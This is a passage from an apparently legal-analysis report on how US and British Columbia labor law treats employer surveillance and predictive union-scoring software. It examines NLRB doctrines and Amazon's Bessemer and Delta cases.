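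This would deal with the problem that disclosure leaves, since workers could negotiate for time away from the scanner. But she acknowledges that it would need a large change in the law, and the law has since moved the other way. The Board's 2023 *Cemex* decision made bargaining orders easier to get. The Ninth Circuit upheld it, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). Carey wants the Board to overturn it. Mignucci also points out that workers already fired by an algorithm might not get their jobs back, because the Act bars the Board from reinstating anyone dismissed for cause, and an employer would say that a missed quota is cause.

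Charlotte Garden's law review article *Labor Organizing in the Age of Surveillance* (2018) discussed more modest safeguards, which Abruzzo said she would consider adding to her own. One was to limit who may see monitoring data. Another was to let employees respond before the employer disciplines them based on it. In the warehouse, the first could restrict location records to safety staff and keep them from the managers running an anti-union campaign. The second would let a worker explain that she was idle because the conveyor had jammed. Neither would give workers more time to talk, but they would probably cost employers little.

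In July 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, the two groups behind the white paper by Frerick and colleagues, proposed that the Board presume the more intrusive forms of electronic surveillance illegal, require employers to disclose all workplace surveillance, and treat algorithmic management as a per se violation, which no business reason can excuse. The first two proposals resemble Abruzzo's framework, although she would have let some employers keep some monitoring secret.

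The per se rule is the least convincing part. The definition of algorithmic management that Abruzzo borrowed includes any tool that uses worker data to help managers make decisions remotely, so it could cover a program that drafts the week's shifts from employees' stated preferences. A ban with no defense would treat that program the same as the scanner. Mignucci's version is easier to justify because an employer could make its software lawful by bargaining over it. The white paper also calls on Congress to pass legislation, which would give stronger protections a firmer legal basis than a Board decision could.

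### Employers' objections

Employers' lawyers objected to Abruzzo's memo within days. Fisher Phillips' *NLRB General Counsel Announces Plans to Crack Down on Workplace Monitoring Practices* (2022) called the burdens on employers unprecedented. The firm complained that a company would have to defend monitoring that treated everyone alike, even where nobody was trying to organize, on the assumption that it could inhibit protected activity. A company that proved it had no alternative could still lose when the Board balanced the interests. Chasen, writing for the HR Policy Association, also thought the test set "an exceedingly high bar" at a time when work depends on digital communication.

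An ordinary shop with a camera over the cash register might reasonably want to know in advance whether it was breaking the law, but it can't learn that from a test that looks at all of an employer's practices together. Abruzzo wrote about "intrusive or abusive" monitoring but gave examples as common as security cameras and GPS. If the Board adopted the framework, it could reduce the uncertainty by naming a few practices that are normally lawful.

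However, the burden is less strange than Fisher Phillips suggested. Employers who photograph employees' protected activity have had to justify doing so since at least 1993, and the employer is the one that knows why it bought a system and what alternatives it considered. The firm advised clients to write down their reasons for monitoring beforehand, tailor the monitoring to those reasons and consider limiting it to working time. An employer that followed this advice would already have much of its defense.

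Fisher Phillips also argued that companies might give up tools that protect safety and trade secrets, but a safety tool like the forklift alarm would survive Abruzzo's test. Some security measures, such as software that looks for stolen files, work better if the thief doesn't know about them, and Abruzzo's exception for covert monitoring was presumably meant for such cases. The firm called compulsory disclosure "virtually unprecedented", but Chasen noted that New York, Connecticut and Delaware already required notice of electronic monitoring.

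The objection most likely to succeed in court today is that the Board lacks the authority to create such a test. Since the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, courts have rejected several of the Board's doctrines. Law360's *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law* reported that in July 2026 the D.C. Circuit relied on the Supreme Court's ruling to strike down a rule protecting unions from removal after a business changes hands.

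A closer parallel is the Board's 2022 decision on union T-shirts and badges at Tesla, which presumed that any restriction on union insignia was illegal unless the employer could justify it. On September 2, 2026, the Second Circuit joined the Fifth Circuit in rejecting that approach, according to the law firm Benesch. The court told the Board to consider how far the employer had intruded on employees' rights, whether its policy was neutral and consistently enforced, and the context. A scanner that times every worker would do well on neutrality, even if it intruded heavily on employees' rights.

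Supporters of Abruzzo's test can reasonably respond that Section 8(a)(1) forbids interference whatever the employer's motive. They can also cite *Republic Aviation* (1945), the case the Second Circuit directed the Board back to, in which the Supreme Court accepted a Board presumption that employers may not ban union solicitation during breaks. Abruzzo's test also included a balancing step, but the employer would reach that step only after proving that it had no less damaging alternative, which is stricter than weighing everything at once. A future General Counsel might do better to treat the availability of alternatives as one factor in the balance.

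### Work rules as another route

Abruzzo did win a similar argument about written rules. In 2022 she urged the Board to judge workplace rules by their effect on an economically vulnerable employee, and to allow those that restrict organizing only if they are narrowly tailored. In *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), the Board adopted a similar standard for rules that don't mention protected activity. If an employee who depends on the job could reasonably read a rule as discouraging such activity, the Board presumes that the rule is illegal. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that a narrower rule would not serve a legitimate and substantial interest. The decision overruled *Boeing* (2017), which had set a test more favorable to employers.

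Under *Stericycle*, the General Counsel could challenge monitoring rules in an employee handbook without showing that a manager had used them against an organizer. A warehouse might, for example, require employees to carry the scanner throughout their shift, including breaks, or tell them that it may record their conversations at any time. Stern Produce's written warnings to drivers about monitoring counted in its favor at the D.C. Circuit, but under *Stericycle* the General Counsel could argue that such warnings themselves discourage drivers from organizing.

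This route has limits. Fisher Phillips noted before the decision came out that employers don't put all their monitoring practices in writing, and a system like Atlas can run without a written rule. Another limit is that the usual remedy is to withdraw or rewrite the rule, so a company might delete the sentence about the scanner but keep using it.

*Stericycle* was still good law in September 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) advised employers to keep following it, and no known Board decision has overruled it since. It has already lost much of its practical force, however. In February, Carey told the regional offices to focus on obvious violations and to seek settlements in cases based only on a rule's existence, with no sign that the employer enforced the rule or that it affected anyone. She has also asked the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell.

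It is uncertain what standard might replace *Stericycle*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended *Boeing* as predictable, but Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* noted that critics had found that test too complex, and the firm expected some more lenient standard. Under such a standard, an employer could probably require workers to carry a scanner during working time but probably could not forbid them to discuss its data with one another, since Carey's example of a rule worth prosecuting is an outright ban on discussing wages.

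## Is it illegal in the United States to predict who will unionize?

The Board does not appear to have decided whether an employer breaks the law just by predicting that workers will organize. Its surveillance cases concern employers who watched organizing or seemed to, and Abruzzo's proposed test, which might have covered prediction, never became law. Consultants sell predictive analytics in this unsettled area. HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021) explains that managers may not threaten, interrogate, make promises to or spy on workers, a rule known as TIPS. Predictive analytics is meant for use before anyone shows signs of organizing, when an employer can still act to head off a drive.

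An employer that acts early can still break the law. Older rules govern what employers ask, whom they hire and why they punish people, and some of these rules protect workers who have not yet done any organizing.

### Inferring a view and asking for it

A score predicting whether a named worker supports the union gives a manager information he might otherwise get by asking her. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) once treated such questions as illegal in themselves. After courts disapproved, the Board began asking whether a question was coercive in all the circumstances, as the Second Circuit recounts in *NLRB v. Lorben Corporation* (1965). The modern authority is *Rossmore House* (1984), in which the Board found that an employer had not coerced an open union supporter by questioning him about the union. The Ninth Circuit rejected the union's appeal in *Hotel Employees & Restaurant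 Employees Union, Local 11 v. NLRB* (1985).

The Board weighs five factors, which *Federal Mogul Corp*, a later appeals decision, sets out in full:

- whether the employer has a history of hostility to unions
- what it wanted to know, and whether it seemed to want grounds for acting against individuals
- how senior the questioner was
- where and how the questioning took place
- whether the employee answered truthfully

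The factors come from *Bonnie Bourne v. National Labor Relations Board*, a 1964 case in which low-ranking supervisors had asked questions such as "How is the union doing?" The court did not hold the employer liable, and contrasted those questions with "Who are the ring leaders?"

An individual-level score is meant to identify who is leading the organizing, so the second factor, the nature of the information sought, weighs against it. But the factors covering the questioner's seniority, the setting and the truthfulness of the reply all presuppose a conversation. The Board uses the factors to judge whether an employee would have felt coerced, and a worker who doesn't know about her score can't feel coerced by it. Calculating a score is therefore probably not interrogation.

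There is a decent argument that prediction itself is illegal. A worker whose manager asks about the union can change the subject or lie, but she can't do either with software that infers her views from her sick days and survey answers. The NLRB has protected employees' thoughts in one narrow setting. *Sunbelt Rentals* (2022) reaffirmed that an employer interviewing employees to prepare its defense to a charge may not probe their "subjective state of mind". That rule covers only questions. To extend it to inference, the Board would have to hold that Section 8(a)(1) protects a worker's choice about whether to reveal her views. Rulings from the 1940s against secret surveillance support that reading but don't go that far.

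Polls have stricter rules. Struksnes, a construction company, had its employees sign an open poll about the union. After the D.C. Circuit (1965) sent the case back, the Board set five conditions for polls in 1967. The Eighth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Harry F. Berggren & Sons, Inc* (1969) quotes them. The employer must conduct the poll to check a union's claim of majority support, tell employees that purpose, promise not to retaliate, and use a secret ballot. It also must not have committed unfair labor practices or otherwise created a coercive atmosphere.

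An "employee listening" survey that asked about unions would be easy to attack as an unlawful poll, since the employer would usually have no union's claim to check and would not tell workers the real purpose. A survey that asks only about managers, pay and restrooms is much harder to call a poll, even if software turns the answers into a union score. The employer gets similar information, but the Board's rules concern what it asked.

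### Turning applicants away

The law is clearest on hiring. In *Phelps Dodge* (1941), the basis for Abruzzo's claim about algorithms, the Supreme Court held that a copper company could not refuse to hire men because they belonged to a union. Under *FES*, a 2000 Board decision, the General Counsel must show that the employer was hiring, that the applicant had the relevant experience or training, and that hostility to unions contributed to the rejection. The employer can still win by proving that it would have rejected the applicant anyway. Since 2007, the General Counsel must also be ready to prove that the applicant genuinely wanted the job.

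The men in *Phelps Dodge* already had union ties, but a prediction may concern someone who has never thought about joining. A 1997 case, *Koronis Parts*, is closer to that situation. The Board found that the employer had broken the law by ending a woman's employment, or refusing to hire her, because it suspected that she "likely would become a supporter of the Union". An individual-level score estimates roughly that likelihood.

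### Firing someone for what she might do

The closest precedent for acting on a prediction is the NLRB's *Parexel International, LLC* (2011). Theresa Neuschafer was a nurse at a Baltimore clinic where Parexel ran drug studies. In July 2006 a colleague who had left and come back told her, falsely, that he had returned with a raise. He said his wife would get one too, because their manager, a fellow South African, would look after them. Neuschafer told her supervisor that perhaps the whole unit should quit and come back with a raise. The manager and a human resources consultant asked her whether she had discussed the conversation with anyone else. She said she hadn't, and six days later the company fired her.

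An administrative law judge found that Parexel fired Neuschafer partly as a "pre-emptive strike" to keep her from talking to other employees, but he dismissed the claim because he thought she had not yet engaged in concerted activity. The Board reversed him. It assumed that she had done nothing protected and held that an employer who acts to prevent protected activity, to "nip it in the bud", violates Section 8(a)(1) "without more". The Board reasoned that because an employer may not threaten to fire a worker to stop her from discussing wages, it may not fire her to make sure she never does. Parexel appealed but then settled. According to the NLRB, it paid Neuschafer about $250,000 for back wages and medical expenses, and she chose not to return.

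Liability under *Parexel* depends on the employer's purpose rather than the worker's conduct, so the decision fits predictions well. It also cites cases that protect workers whom an employer has misjudged. Some involve people fired because the employer wrongly believed they had organized, and others involve mass firings in which, as a court put it, "some white sheep suffer along with the black". In the earlier example of a program that scored 1,000 employees, 38 of the 50 people it flagged had no plans to organize. If the company fired all 50 to prevent a union drive, those 38 would have as good a claim as the 12 who planned to organize.

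The General Counsel still has to prove the purpose, and the NLRB's decision in *Matrix Equities, Inc.* (2017) shows how hard that can be. Brian Burns had worked in human resources at a real estate company for two weeks when he emailed the office manager a long letter of complaints, in which he said he was giving "serious thought" to contacting the labor board and trying to form a union. She read it in front of him and fired him. The Board found no violation. The manager had hired Burns to help fix the company's legal compliance, and the Board believed her testimony that she felt betrayed when he threatened to report the problems instead. The Board also noted that she had not asked Burns whether he had talked to anyone else, a question Parexel's manager had asked Neuschafer.

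Even a written plan to organize, followed at once by a firing, was not enough. A score could be better evidence than Burns's letter. If a manager opens a file labeled "likelihood to organize" and transfers the worker the next day, the label shows what the manager had in mind. But vendors choose the labels, and one like "engagement risk" would let the employer offer another explanation.

*Parexel* may be overruled. Brian Hayes, who dissented, called it unprecedented to find an unlawful motive for a firing when nobody had engaged in concerted activity. In *Matrix Equities*, the Republican chairman, Philip Miscimarra, agreed with the result but wrote that *Parexel* was wrongly decided. The present majority has the votes to adopt his view, but it would then have to explain what remains of *Koronis Parts* and similar cases, which *Parexel* treated as established law.

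### Is a probability knowledge?

In most retaliation cases the Board applies the test from *Wright Line* (1980), which the Supreme Court approved in 1983. The General Counsel must prove that the worker engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer's hostility toward that activity was a motivating factor in the punishment. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway, according to Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* (2026).

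The last part of the General Counsel's case usually depends on inference. In its *Wright Line* opinion, the NLRB observed that an employer will "rarely, if ever, baldly assert" that it punished someone for union activity. Sometimes, though, an employer puts its reasons in writing. In September 2026 the Board ruled against the software company Snowflake for firing an engineer who had criticized a new coding policy on behalf of his colleagues. The evidence included an HR memo that gave his comments as a reason.

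A prediction score makes it harder to establish that an employer knew about a worker's union activity. Suppose a company flags a worker named Dana, and only 24 percent of the people it flags turn out to be organizers. Dana has signed a union card, but her manager has seen only the flag. The NLRB accepts belief in place of knowledge. In *Signature Flight Support*, it repeated that an employer may not fire employees because it believes they engaged in, or intended to engage in, concerted activity. But a manager who understood that the flag meant a 24 percent chance would believe that Dana probably wasn't organizing.

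A rule under which the Board counted a score as a belief only above a threshold, say 50 percent, would be a poor one, because a manager who transfers Dana at 24 percent to be safe has the same purpose as one who waits for 90 percent. *Parexel* avoids this problem because it covers an employer who acts to reduce a risk. A careful General Counsel would therefore argue both theories from the start. Hayes's main objection in *Parexel* was that the General Counsel had litigated only what Neuschafer did, so the company had no warning that it must defend itself over what she might do.

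Sometimes the General Counsel wouldn't need the score to prove that the employer knew about protected activity, because the data behind the score already recorded that activity. Workers who complain together about pay on a company message board are acting in concert, and the employer has read what they wrote. The NLRB (2026) summarized an appeals ruling about a company that fired several employees after one circulated a spreadsheet of salaries. The Board had found that the others were fired for protected online chats about the spreadsheet and their working conditions. The court upheld the Board's finding for the worker who made the spreadsheet. Software that raises a person's score for posts like these is counting protected activity.

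The employer will often defend itself with a record of missed targets. In a case from earlier this year that Duane Morris describes, a hospital showed that it would have fired a leading union organizer anyway for looking at a patient's records. It had fired others for comparable breaches, and the manager who reported her didn't know about her union work. Software that logs every missed target makes such reasons easy to find, but the same logs could hurt an employer. If 60 people missed the target one week and the employer disciplined only Dana, she could use the logs to show that it treated her differently.

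### Whose motive counts?

Software can't be hostile to unions, so the General Counsel has to look for hostility in the people who chose or used it. A similar problem arose with human decision-makers in *Signature Flight Support*. A supervisor named Rios recommended firing three employees without investigating, and the judge found that higher management "rubber-stamped" her recommendation. An uninformed manager's approval shouldn't excuse a firing that a supervisor recommended for an anti-union reason.

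The same logic applies to a manager who approves whatever a program recommends. If the company bought the program to predict organizing, it settled its purpose when it chose what to predict. It should not matter that the manager who carried out the transfer thought the score measured morale. It also should not matter that the vendor wrote the code, because the employer decided to use the result.

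The law is harder to apply when a program was built for another purpose. A program trained to predict who will quit might give organizers bad scores because they complain more. The company would not have intended this, and discrimination under Section 8(a)(3) normally requires intent. Frerick and colleagues imagine a scheduling program that unintentionally penalizes the overlapping shifts in which workers talk to each other. A worker would have to show that the program's design worked against organizing, without having access to that design. The Supreme Court has let the Board find discrimination without separate proof of motive when an employer's conduct is "inherently destructive" of employees' rights, but a program that schedules everyone by the same rule is unlikely to meet that standard.

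The legal position changes if the company learns what its program is doing. An HR analyst might notice that most of the people it marks as likely to quit signed a petition last spring. If the company keeps using the program for discipline, the General Counsel could argue that this choice shows motive. An employer therefore takes on legal risk by checking whom its program marks.

### Scores for whole sites

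A site-level score doesn't single out a worker whose treatment the General Counsel could build a case around, and an employer can act on it against everyone at the site, most drastically by closing the site. The leading case on such closings is *Textile Workers Union v. Darlington Manufacturing Co.* (1965). Workers at a South Carolina mill narrowly voted for a union in September 1956, and within a few months the company shut the mill and sold its machinery. The family that controlled the company also controlled other mills. The Supreme Court held that an employer may close its whole business for any reason, including hostility to a union, but may not close part of it in order to "chill unionism" at the remaining parts if it could reasonably have foreseen that effect.

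Suppose a retailer closes a store because the store's score is bad, before anyone there has mentioned a union, and tells the staff that sales were disappointing. The retailer's motive is to avoid a union, but it would probably win under *Darlington*, which protects workers at the remaining stores and does little for those at the closed one. Workers at other stores have no reason to connect the closure with organizing, so it is hard to say that the retailer aimed to frighten them or could have foreseen doing so. It would be in much more trouble if it closed the store a week after a public petition for an election, because staff elsewhere would conclude that the petition was the reason.

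Smaller measures against a site, such as laying off a whole shift, don't get the special treatment that closures get under *Darlington*. The mass-firing cases help the General Counsel with these measures, because she would need to prove why the company cut the shift but not which of its members were organizing.

### One warehouse, six responses

Suppose a company's system gives a 400-person warehouse a bad rating, based on injuries, turnover and complaints about the pace of work. No manager has heard anything about a union. The company then takes six steps in response.

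No existing test clearly forbids an employer from scoring workers on how likely they are to unionize and keeping the score to itself. If the employer hasn't questioned workers and there was no organizing to observe when it collected the data, a charge would probably fail. But if the score draws on posts from a closed Facebook group that an HR employee joined under a false name, the NLRB General Counsel could challenge how the company got the posts without attacking the score. And if a supervisor tells a worker that "we know your shift is the problem", he may create an impression of surveillance.

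Next the company sends in consultants to argue against unions. Section 8(c) allows this if they make no threats or promises, even if the company chose the warehouse by its score. But the Board held in 2024 that an employer may not require workers to attend such meetings under threat of discipline (NLRB, *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful*). That ruling may not survive, since Carey asked the Board to overturn it in a motion of May 13, 2026, Benesch reports, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) listed it among the precedents the new majority will probably revisit. A California law protecting workers who skip these meetings won't replace the ruling for now, because a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the law (Bruenig, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*, October 2026).

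The consultants also need to be careful about questioning employees. The NLRB has distinguished *Rossmore House* in a case where a supervisor asked employees about their union activities, not their opinions, and most of them had not openly supported the union. Employees at a warehouse that nobody knows to be organizing have not openly supported a union either. A single question may still be lawful. The National Law Review describes a case in which a manager, while firing a man for poor attendance, asked if he had seen the organizer, and a judge dismissed the complaint.

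The company then holds meetings to ask workers what is bothering them. During a union drive, the Board will infer from meetings like these that the employer is promising to fix the problems if workers stay away from the union, unless it already had a habit of asking. The employer can rebut the inference, for instance by making clear that it promises nothing. Here the company knows of no drive, so the meetings are probably lawful. The General Counsel might cite *Parexel* and argue that the company wants to stop organizing before it starts. But *Parexel* was about a firing, and a Board controlled by either party would probably hesitate to extend it to an employer that repairs the restrooms. If union cards were already circulating and managers knew it, the company would probably lose. A company that asks its staff a question every day, as Amazon does, would have a better defense, because it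 could say that it was only continuing its usual practice.

After the meetings, the company installs cameras in the break room. The Board forbids employers to introduce new monitoring in response to organizing, but this company responded to a forecast of organizing. The better view is that the rule still applies, because the company departed from its normal practice in order to catch union activity when it came. The company could argue that there was nothing yet for the cameras to observe. If a memo links the cameras to the score, the General Counsel would have a good chance of winning, though no known precedent addresses the point. The company would be safer if its safety department requested the cameras and it installed them on the loading dock, where the injuries happened.

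The fifth response is to transfer Dana, whom a second program has picked out as a likely organizer, to a night shift across town. If the company knows or believes that she has signed a card, *Wright Line* applies. If she has done nothing, *Parexel* applies. Her keeping her job is not a defense, because Section 8(a)(3) covers working conditions as well as firing. On these facts the transfer is illegal under either case, and the Board could order the company to move her back. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the program's output is in evidence. If it is, the company would have to prove that it needed someone with her skills across town and would have chosen her anyway. Otherwise, the Board would see only a routine staffing decision about a worker with no known union activity.

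Finally, the company runs the same program on job applicants and rejects those with high scores. This is the clearest violation of the six. The company is hiring, and it turns away qualified people to keep out likely union supporters, as in *Koronis Parts*. The rejected applicants are the least likely to complain, since someone who never hears back has no reason to suspect a union score. The best witness would probably be someone inside the company who knows what the program is for.

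## What have labor boards decided about Amazon and other monitored workplaces?

In May 2026, Unifor offered British Columbia's labor board Amazon's documents about Atlas, a union-prediction system, but the board refused to consider them. The Amazon cases that boards have decided concern people's actions, such as watching union supporters or hiring extra staff to outnumber them. Workers in Bessemer, Alabama, have an order for a third election, while workers in Delta, British Columbia, have a union contract. The outcomes differ partly because Amazon's conduct in Delta was worse and partly because British Columbia's board has stronger powers.

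### Three elections in Bessemer

The union lost heavily at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse in 2021, but the NLRB ordered a second election. During the first vote, Amazon had a mailbox installed at the warehouse, told workers to use it for their ballots and surrounded it with anti-union messages, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge orders a third union election at Amazon warehouse in Bessemer* (2024). The mailbox stood in a parking lot under surveillance, as Michigan Public's *Amazon ordered to let workers vote on unionizing* (2024) noted. Workers could reasonably suspect that the company was tracking who voted, whether or not it was. The second election, in early 2022, had no clear result because hundreds of ballots were contested.

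In *Amazon.com Services, LLC* (2024), administrative law judge Michael Silverstein decided nine charges together with the dispute over the second union vote at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama. He found that managers had watched employees' union activities, threatened that the warehouse would close if they voted for the union, and removed union literature from places where anti-union literature was on display. *Amazon workers in Alabama will have third labor union vote* (Riddle, 2024) counted six violations.

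Silverstein ordered a third election and required Amazon to post notices. He refused the union's requests for access to Amazon's meetings with workers and for labor law training for supervisors, because he had found isolated violations by only four of the warehouse's more than one hundred managers. That reason is fair if the four acted on their own, but it would be a poor one in a case about software, since one dashboard can affect every worker in the building without any manager misbehaving. The ruling was not based on the scanners and messaging that Wiggin studied at the same warehouse.

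Both sides said they would appeal, and the Board does not appear to have ruled since. Alabama Political Reporter noted that everyone who worked at Bessemer during the first election may have left, because a 2021 investigation had found annual turnover of 150 percent at Amazon warehouses. With turnover that high, most people who eventually read the notice will not have met the managers it concerns.

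### Algorithms in Missouri, documents at Google

After Abruzzo published her memo on electronic monitoring, workers at STL8, an Amazon warehouse in St. Peters, near St. Louis, filed a charge alleging that Amazon's "intrusive algorithms" and other controls interfered with their Section 7 rights. The charge challenged the software itself, relying on her theory rather than on a claim that a manager had singled out an organizer.

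The charge does not appear to have led to a complaint, and the regional office has had little reason to issue one since Cowen withdrew the memo. Even if the charge had succeeded, the remedy would have been difficult, because the Board would have had to tell Amazon how to run its warehouse rather than order it to rehire someone.

The General Counsel's office issued a complaint against Google in December 2020. It alleged that the company had spied on employees by looking at slides one of them had made in support of a union drive, and had unlawfully questioned others. The complaint's claim about calendars concerned Laurence Berland, whom Google fired after he viewed colleagues' calendars while opposing its use of IRI Consultants, the firm behind the dossiers on hospital workers. Google said it was enforcing its data-security rules, but the complaint alleged that its rule against viewing certain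 calendars was unlawful. Employees had separately accused Google in 2019 of building a browser tool to flag large meetings. Google said the tool was meant to reduce calendar spam.

The Board does not appear to have decided the surveillance claim. The case would have been a useful test because Google staff could open many of one another's files. A manager who reads an organizer's slides at such a company is doing what any colleague could do, so the decision would probably have depended on why the manager opened them.

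### Hiring against the union in Delta

The most detailed ruling on Amazon's conduct comes from British Columbia. A union there can win certification without a vote if at least 55 percent of the workers sign union cards, and it gets a vote if at least 45 percent do. Unifor applied to represent the Delta warehouse in April 2024, believing that about 575 people worked there. It withdrew the application after Amazon said the number was 640, and applied again in May.

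*Amazon Workers Win a Union as Company's Tactics Slammed* (Phan Nay, 2025) reports that 148 people meanwhile started at Amazon between March and June, 58 more than the company had planned. Those 58 alone raised the number of cards Unifor needed for a vote by 26, and organizers had not yet met any of them. Amazon said that it had planned the hiring earlier and had enough work to justify it. Gurleen Sahota, the vice-chair who decided the case, rejected both explanations. The hiring did not match previous years, an employee testified that the busy season ran from August to December, and Slack messages showed managers trying to increase hiring.

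Amazon managers from outside the province also came to the warehouse daily, and Sahota found that they were "attempting to determine the levels of union support". Managers phoned employees on leave for "wellness checks" and discussed the union with them. The company supervised work more closely but also suddenly made conditions less harsh, according to heise online's *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com* (2025), much as it had in Bessemer.

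Sahota accepted that some of the campaign might have been defensible, but held that Amazon's conduct "cannot be considered in isolation" and had to be judged as a whole, in the context of a vulnerable workplace. This is the clearest difference from the reasoning in Bessemer, where Silverstein counted the managers who had broken the law. Judging the campaign as a whole suits modern monitoring better, because much of the effect of monitoring comes from combining measures that look harmless separately.

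On July 10, 2025, Sahota certified Unifor to represent about 800 workers, and the board did not count the ballots from the 2024 vote. This is called remedial certification, and the board granted it only 13 times between 2014 and 2024, according to Mach (2025), in *BC labour board’s certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province*. Amazon objected that its employees had lost the right to decide for themselves. The objection is serious because a union certified this way may not have majority support. But if the only penalty for breaking the law during a vote is another vote, an employer has little reason to obey it. The Bessemer workers, for example, are still waiting for their third vote.

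Amazon asked the board to reconsider, arguing that it had needed the staff and that free speech protected its campaign. Global News' *Amazon fails in bid to overturn unionization of B.C. facility* reports that the panel accused the company of manipulating the employee list to avoid certification. The panel also held that an employer must stay neutral once a union has applied. In October 2025, Amazon took the case to the Supreme Court of British Columbia (The Logic, 2025).

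### How the Atlas documents came out

Unifor later filed further complaints, including one about anti-union messages on Amazon's internal systems. Rosenblum explains that Amazon had to give documents to the board and the union during those proceedings. Unifor asked the board to consider four of the documents and to let it question an Amazon witness about them, arguing that they could show that hostility to the union had motivated the company's conduct.

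Sagan reports that the board refused because Unifor's original complaints had not mentioned the training of managers. That is an ordinary procedural reason, but Unifor could hardly have complained about training materials it had not seen. The board did not rule on whether Atlas is lawful. Unifor made the documents public by giving them to journalists, and no complaint about the scoring itself appears to have followed.

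### A contract without a handshake

Amazon and Unifor met ten times between December 2025 and February 2026 without agreeing on a first contract. In February, B.C.'s labour board found that Amazon had broken the law again by denying its Delta workers a raise that it had given workers at its other Metro Vancouver sites. HRD's *B.C. labour board slams Amazon over wage freeze at unionized warehouse* (2026) suggested a bill of about $1 million, while Unifor's *Labour board slams Amazon and orders first contract arbitration* (2026) called it "multi-million". Amazon has since raised the workers' pay.

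The main obstacle in the bargaining was algorithmic management, though nobody called it that. Amazon wanted the union to accept its policies on productivity, quality and attendance as reasonable, while keeping the right to change them to match its non-union warehouses. *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a mediator wrote that this "neuters the union from any input into these topics". Even with a contract, the workers could have had no way to dispute how fast Amazon required them to work.

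On August 4, 2026, Associate Chair Andres Barker sent the dispute to binding arbitration and took away Amazon's right to lock the workers out. Amazon had argued that it was only bargaining hard, and that a lockout was expression protected by Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Barker accepted that a lockout could involve free expression but found the order proportionate, given Amazon's conduct. He also wrote that arbitration should not follow automatically from remedial certification. In *The Odyssey*, a law professor's account of the case, Doorey (2026) notes with amusement that Amazon cited the "fundamental right to strike" as a reason not to impose a contract.

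Arbitrator James Dorsey issued the contract, the first at any Amazon site in North America, on November 13. King's *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History* (2026) puts the starting wage for regular entry-level warehouse workers at C$24.15 an hour. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) lists hourly rates reaching C$29 by the end of the three-year contract and severance of up to 18 weeks. Amazon says the terms largely match what workers already had, and King agrees that some preserve existing conditions. The bigger change may be that workers now have a formal way to challenge management's decisions.

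The contract may not last. Amazon has asked the court to suspend it and to overturn the arbitration order, according to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026). Some employees have also applied to remove the union, which British Columbia allows once 12 months have passed since certification. Employees voted on removal in July, before there was a contract, and the ballots are under seal. In Phan Nay's *Inside the Amazon Decertification Campaign* (2026), an organizer said that 10 to 15 employees supported the campaign's Instagram account. The account describes itself as independent of management. Unifor claims that managers helped to create it, but the board had not tested that claim. If the board counts the ballots and the union has lost, Doorey expects the contract to be void.

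Amazon could also close the Delta warehouse. It shut all seven of its Quebec facilities after workers at one of them, in Laval, unionized. Doorey thinks closing Delta to avoid the contract would clearly violate British Columbia's labor code.

### Why drivers rarely get a ruling

The closed Facebook groups that Amazon monitored belonged largely to drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver packages in their own cars and get their shifts through an app. Amazon treats Flex drivers as independent contractors, whom the NLRA does not protect, so the General Counsel would have to prove that they are employees before the Board could consider Amazon's monitoring. The General Counsel would have had a strong surveillance case if the groups had belonged to warehouse employees.

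Deciding whether drivers are employees or contractors takes a long inquiry into who controls the work, who supplies the equipment and whether drivers can make their own profit or loss. The Board changed how it weighs these factors in 2019 and again in 2023. Also in 2019, the General Counsel's office concluded that Uber drivers were contractors and did not prosecute their charges, so the Board never ruled on them. Tracking can help drivers show that they are employees, since an app that times every stop is evidence that the company controls the work. But a driver whom the company has dropped still needs the General Counsel to be willing to make that argument.

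Drivers of Amazon's branded vans are usually employed by small delivery companies that contract with Amazon. In April 2023 the Teamsters announced that they had unionized drivers at one of these, Battle Tested Strategies in California. Amazon had terminated the company's contract, and the union argued that Amazon was a joint employer and had to bargain. Spencer (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls that claim "something of a stretch". In March 2026 Amazon was still appealing a judge's procedural ruling in the case.

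Whether Amazon is a joint employer matters for monitoring because Amazon can hold data about drivers it says it does not employ. If it is not a joint employer, the drivers may only have a claim against a small company that has lost its only customer and never saw the data. The Staten Island ruling on contracted guards does not help the drivers much, because the guards watched Amazon's own employees.

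British Columbia's labor board certified a union for more than 500 Uber drivers in Victoria in July 2025 (Doorey, 2025, *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER*). The province's labor code covers dependent contractors, who are formally self-employed but rely on one business for most of their work. By May 2026, the drivers had the first Uber collective agreement in North America, which Doorey summarized that month. In Europe, courts have directly examined how platforms use drivers' data.

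### What the boards can order

The NLRB cannot fine an employer. It can order the employer to stop, post a notice, reinstate workers and pay the wages they lost, and it can rerun an election. These orders are meant to repair harm rather than punish, so what the employer pays depends on the losses workers can show. Someone whom a manager spied on but did not fire has usually lost no wages, which leaves an order to stop and post a notice. The NLRB issued the same order against Fruehauf's spying in 1935.

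The Board can sometimes order an employer to bargain without an election. In June 2026 Silverstein, the judge in the Bessemer case, ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters at a San Francisco delivery center. He relied on *Cemex*, and according to Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*, the case may give the Board's Republican majority a chance to reconsider that precedent. A bargaining order does not guarantee a contract, because the Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Board may not impose contract terms, even on an employer that has bargained in bad faith.

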